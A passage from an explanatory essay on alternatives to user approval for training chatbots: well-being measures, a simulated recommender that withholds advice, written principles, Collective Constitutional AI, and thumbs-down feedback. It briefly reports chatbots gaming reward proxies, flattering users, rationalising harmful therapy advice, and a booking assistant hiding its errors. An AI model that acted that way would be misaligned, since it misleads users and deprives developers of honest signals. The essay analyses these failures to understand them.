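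Life satisfaction depends on many things besides a chatbot. If one version raised it by 0.01 standard deviations more than another, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the developer would not know which answers had helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, or scoring single answers for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. Both methods make training practical, but they again rely on a quick proxy that a chatbot can learn to satisfy without helping anyone, for instance by ending every answer with a question about how the other person feels.

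A well-being score can also rise for bad reasons. Suppose a hundred users have an average life satisfaction of 24 out of 35. If the ten unhappiest, who average 15, stop using the service, the average among the rest is 25, though nobody's life has improved. A developer can prevent this by continuing to survey everyone who started, including those who leave. A chatbot that persuades users to expect less from their friends or their work is a harder problem, since they may sincerely report being more satisfied. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that long-term measurement could encourage intrusive data collection.

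### Recommending only when it is likely to help

Approval-based systems nearly always recommend something, even when the user would have done better without advice. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates a recommender that can withhold advice. In the simulation, 250 artificial residents chose where to go after work, and each trip's utility was the enjoyment of the activity minus the disutility of getting there.

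The researchers tried two rules. One allows the system to recommend a trip only if it is likely enough to be worth its cost. The other allows a recommendation only if the expected regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available alternative, is small enough. The system applies its ordinary ranking to the trips that pass. If none pass, the resident chooses without a recommendation.

| Recommender | Average utility | Trips not worth their cost | Residents worse off than without advice |
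|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| 60% chance of being worthwhile | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Limited regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender helped on average but left almost as many residents worse off (39.7 per cent) as better off (43.8 per cent). A recommender that limited regret closed about 53 per cent of the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge, and cut the share of worse-off residents by about a fifth. It made no recommendation on 45 per cent of occasions, against 33 per cent for the standard system. Stricter rules eventually lowered utility, because residents lost good suggestions along with bad ones.

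The simulation shows that silence can be valuable when the system has a reasonable estimate of each person's costs and benefits. Uğurel and Yabe wrote the utility function themselves, so the result doesn't show that real platforms can make such estimates. A platform could also game the regret rule. In practice the system compares a recommendation only with other places it might have suggested, so leaving a good local café off the list can make a distant restaurant look like the best option. A company that earns money from each booking has a reason to set a lenient threshold.

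### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. OpenAI publishes such a document, the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that the current version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. It should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value, but it may look beyond them.

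Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says more about long-term interests. It asks Claude to consider a person's immediate request, deeper goals, right to make their own decisions, and well-being. It says Claude should not flatter people or try to get them to use it more. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, so someone who just wants working code doesn't need a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to learn might. It compares the right kind of engagement to that of a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

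Both documents treat approval as evidence of what is good for a person, much as Hausman treats preferences. Principles can also cover people who never rate the answer, such as the other party to a quarrel. But a principle has an effect only if training enforces it. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it did not reduce the share of disempowering ones.

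If another model grades a chatbot's compliance with principles, the chatbot can learn to look principled. For example, it might open with "I'll be honest with you" and then agree with everything. Broad principles also leave room for convenient interpretations. The therapy chatbot in the simulated-user experiments argued that its harmful advice was good for the user, and a grader that accepted such arguments would have rewarded it. Narrow rules are easier to check but fail in unforeseen situations, which is why OpenAI relies more on judgment.

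Companies currently choose the principles they train their models on, can change them, and have a commercial interest in how much the models please people. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues tried an alternative in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles through Polis, and the researchers trained a model on the result. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about equally well on language and mathematics tests.

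This shows that public input is practical and needn't make a model less capable. The method still relies on approval, but people voted on general rules rather than on answers that flattered them. The researchers kept principles that had support across opinion groups. The groups disagreed about a statement that AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the researchers left it out. Requiring agreement produced principles that most participants could accept, but left one of the hardest questions about welfare to whoever trained the model. People outside the United States had no vote, although they use the same chatbots.

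### What approval still does best

A thumbs-down is better than any of these signals at detecting a plain failure, such as code that doesn't run or an answer in the wrong language, because the user can usually see the problem at once and report it with a click. Despite their criticisms, Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for tasks such as coding, summarising and retrieving information.

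Suppose a faulty update raises the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-down from 2 to 6 per cent. About 400 ratings of each version give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, and a large service can collect those in minutes. A world model may not predict the fault, and a note may take a day to appear. A well-being survey may never detect it, and written principles provide no data on failures.

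A thumbs-down is most useful when it prompts someone to find and fix the fault. If the developer instead trains the chatbot to avoid thumbs-downs, the chatbot can also succeed by hiding its errors, as the simulated booking assistant did.
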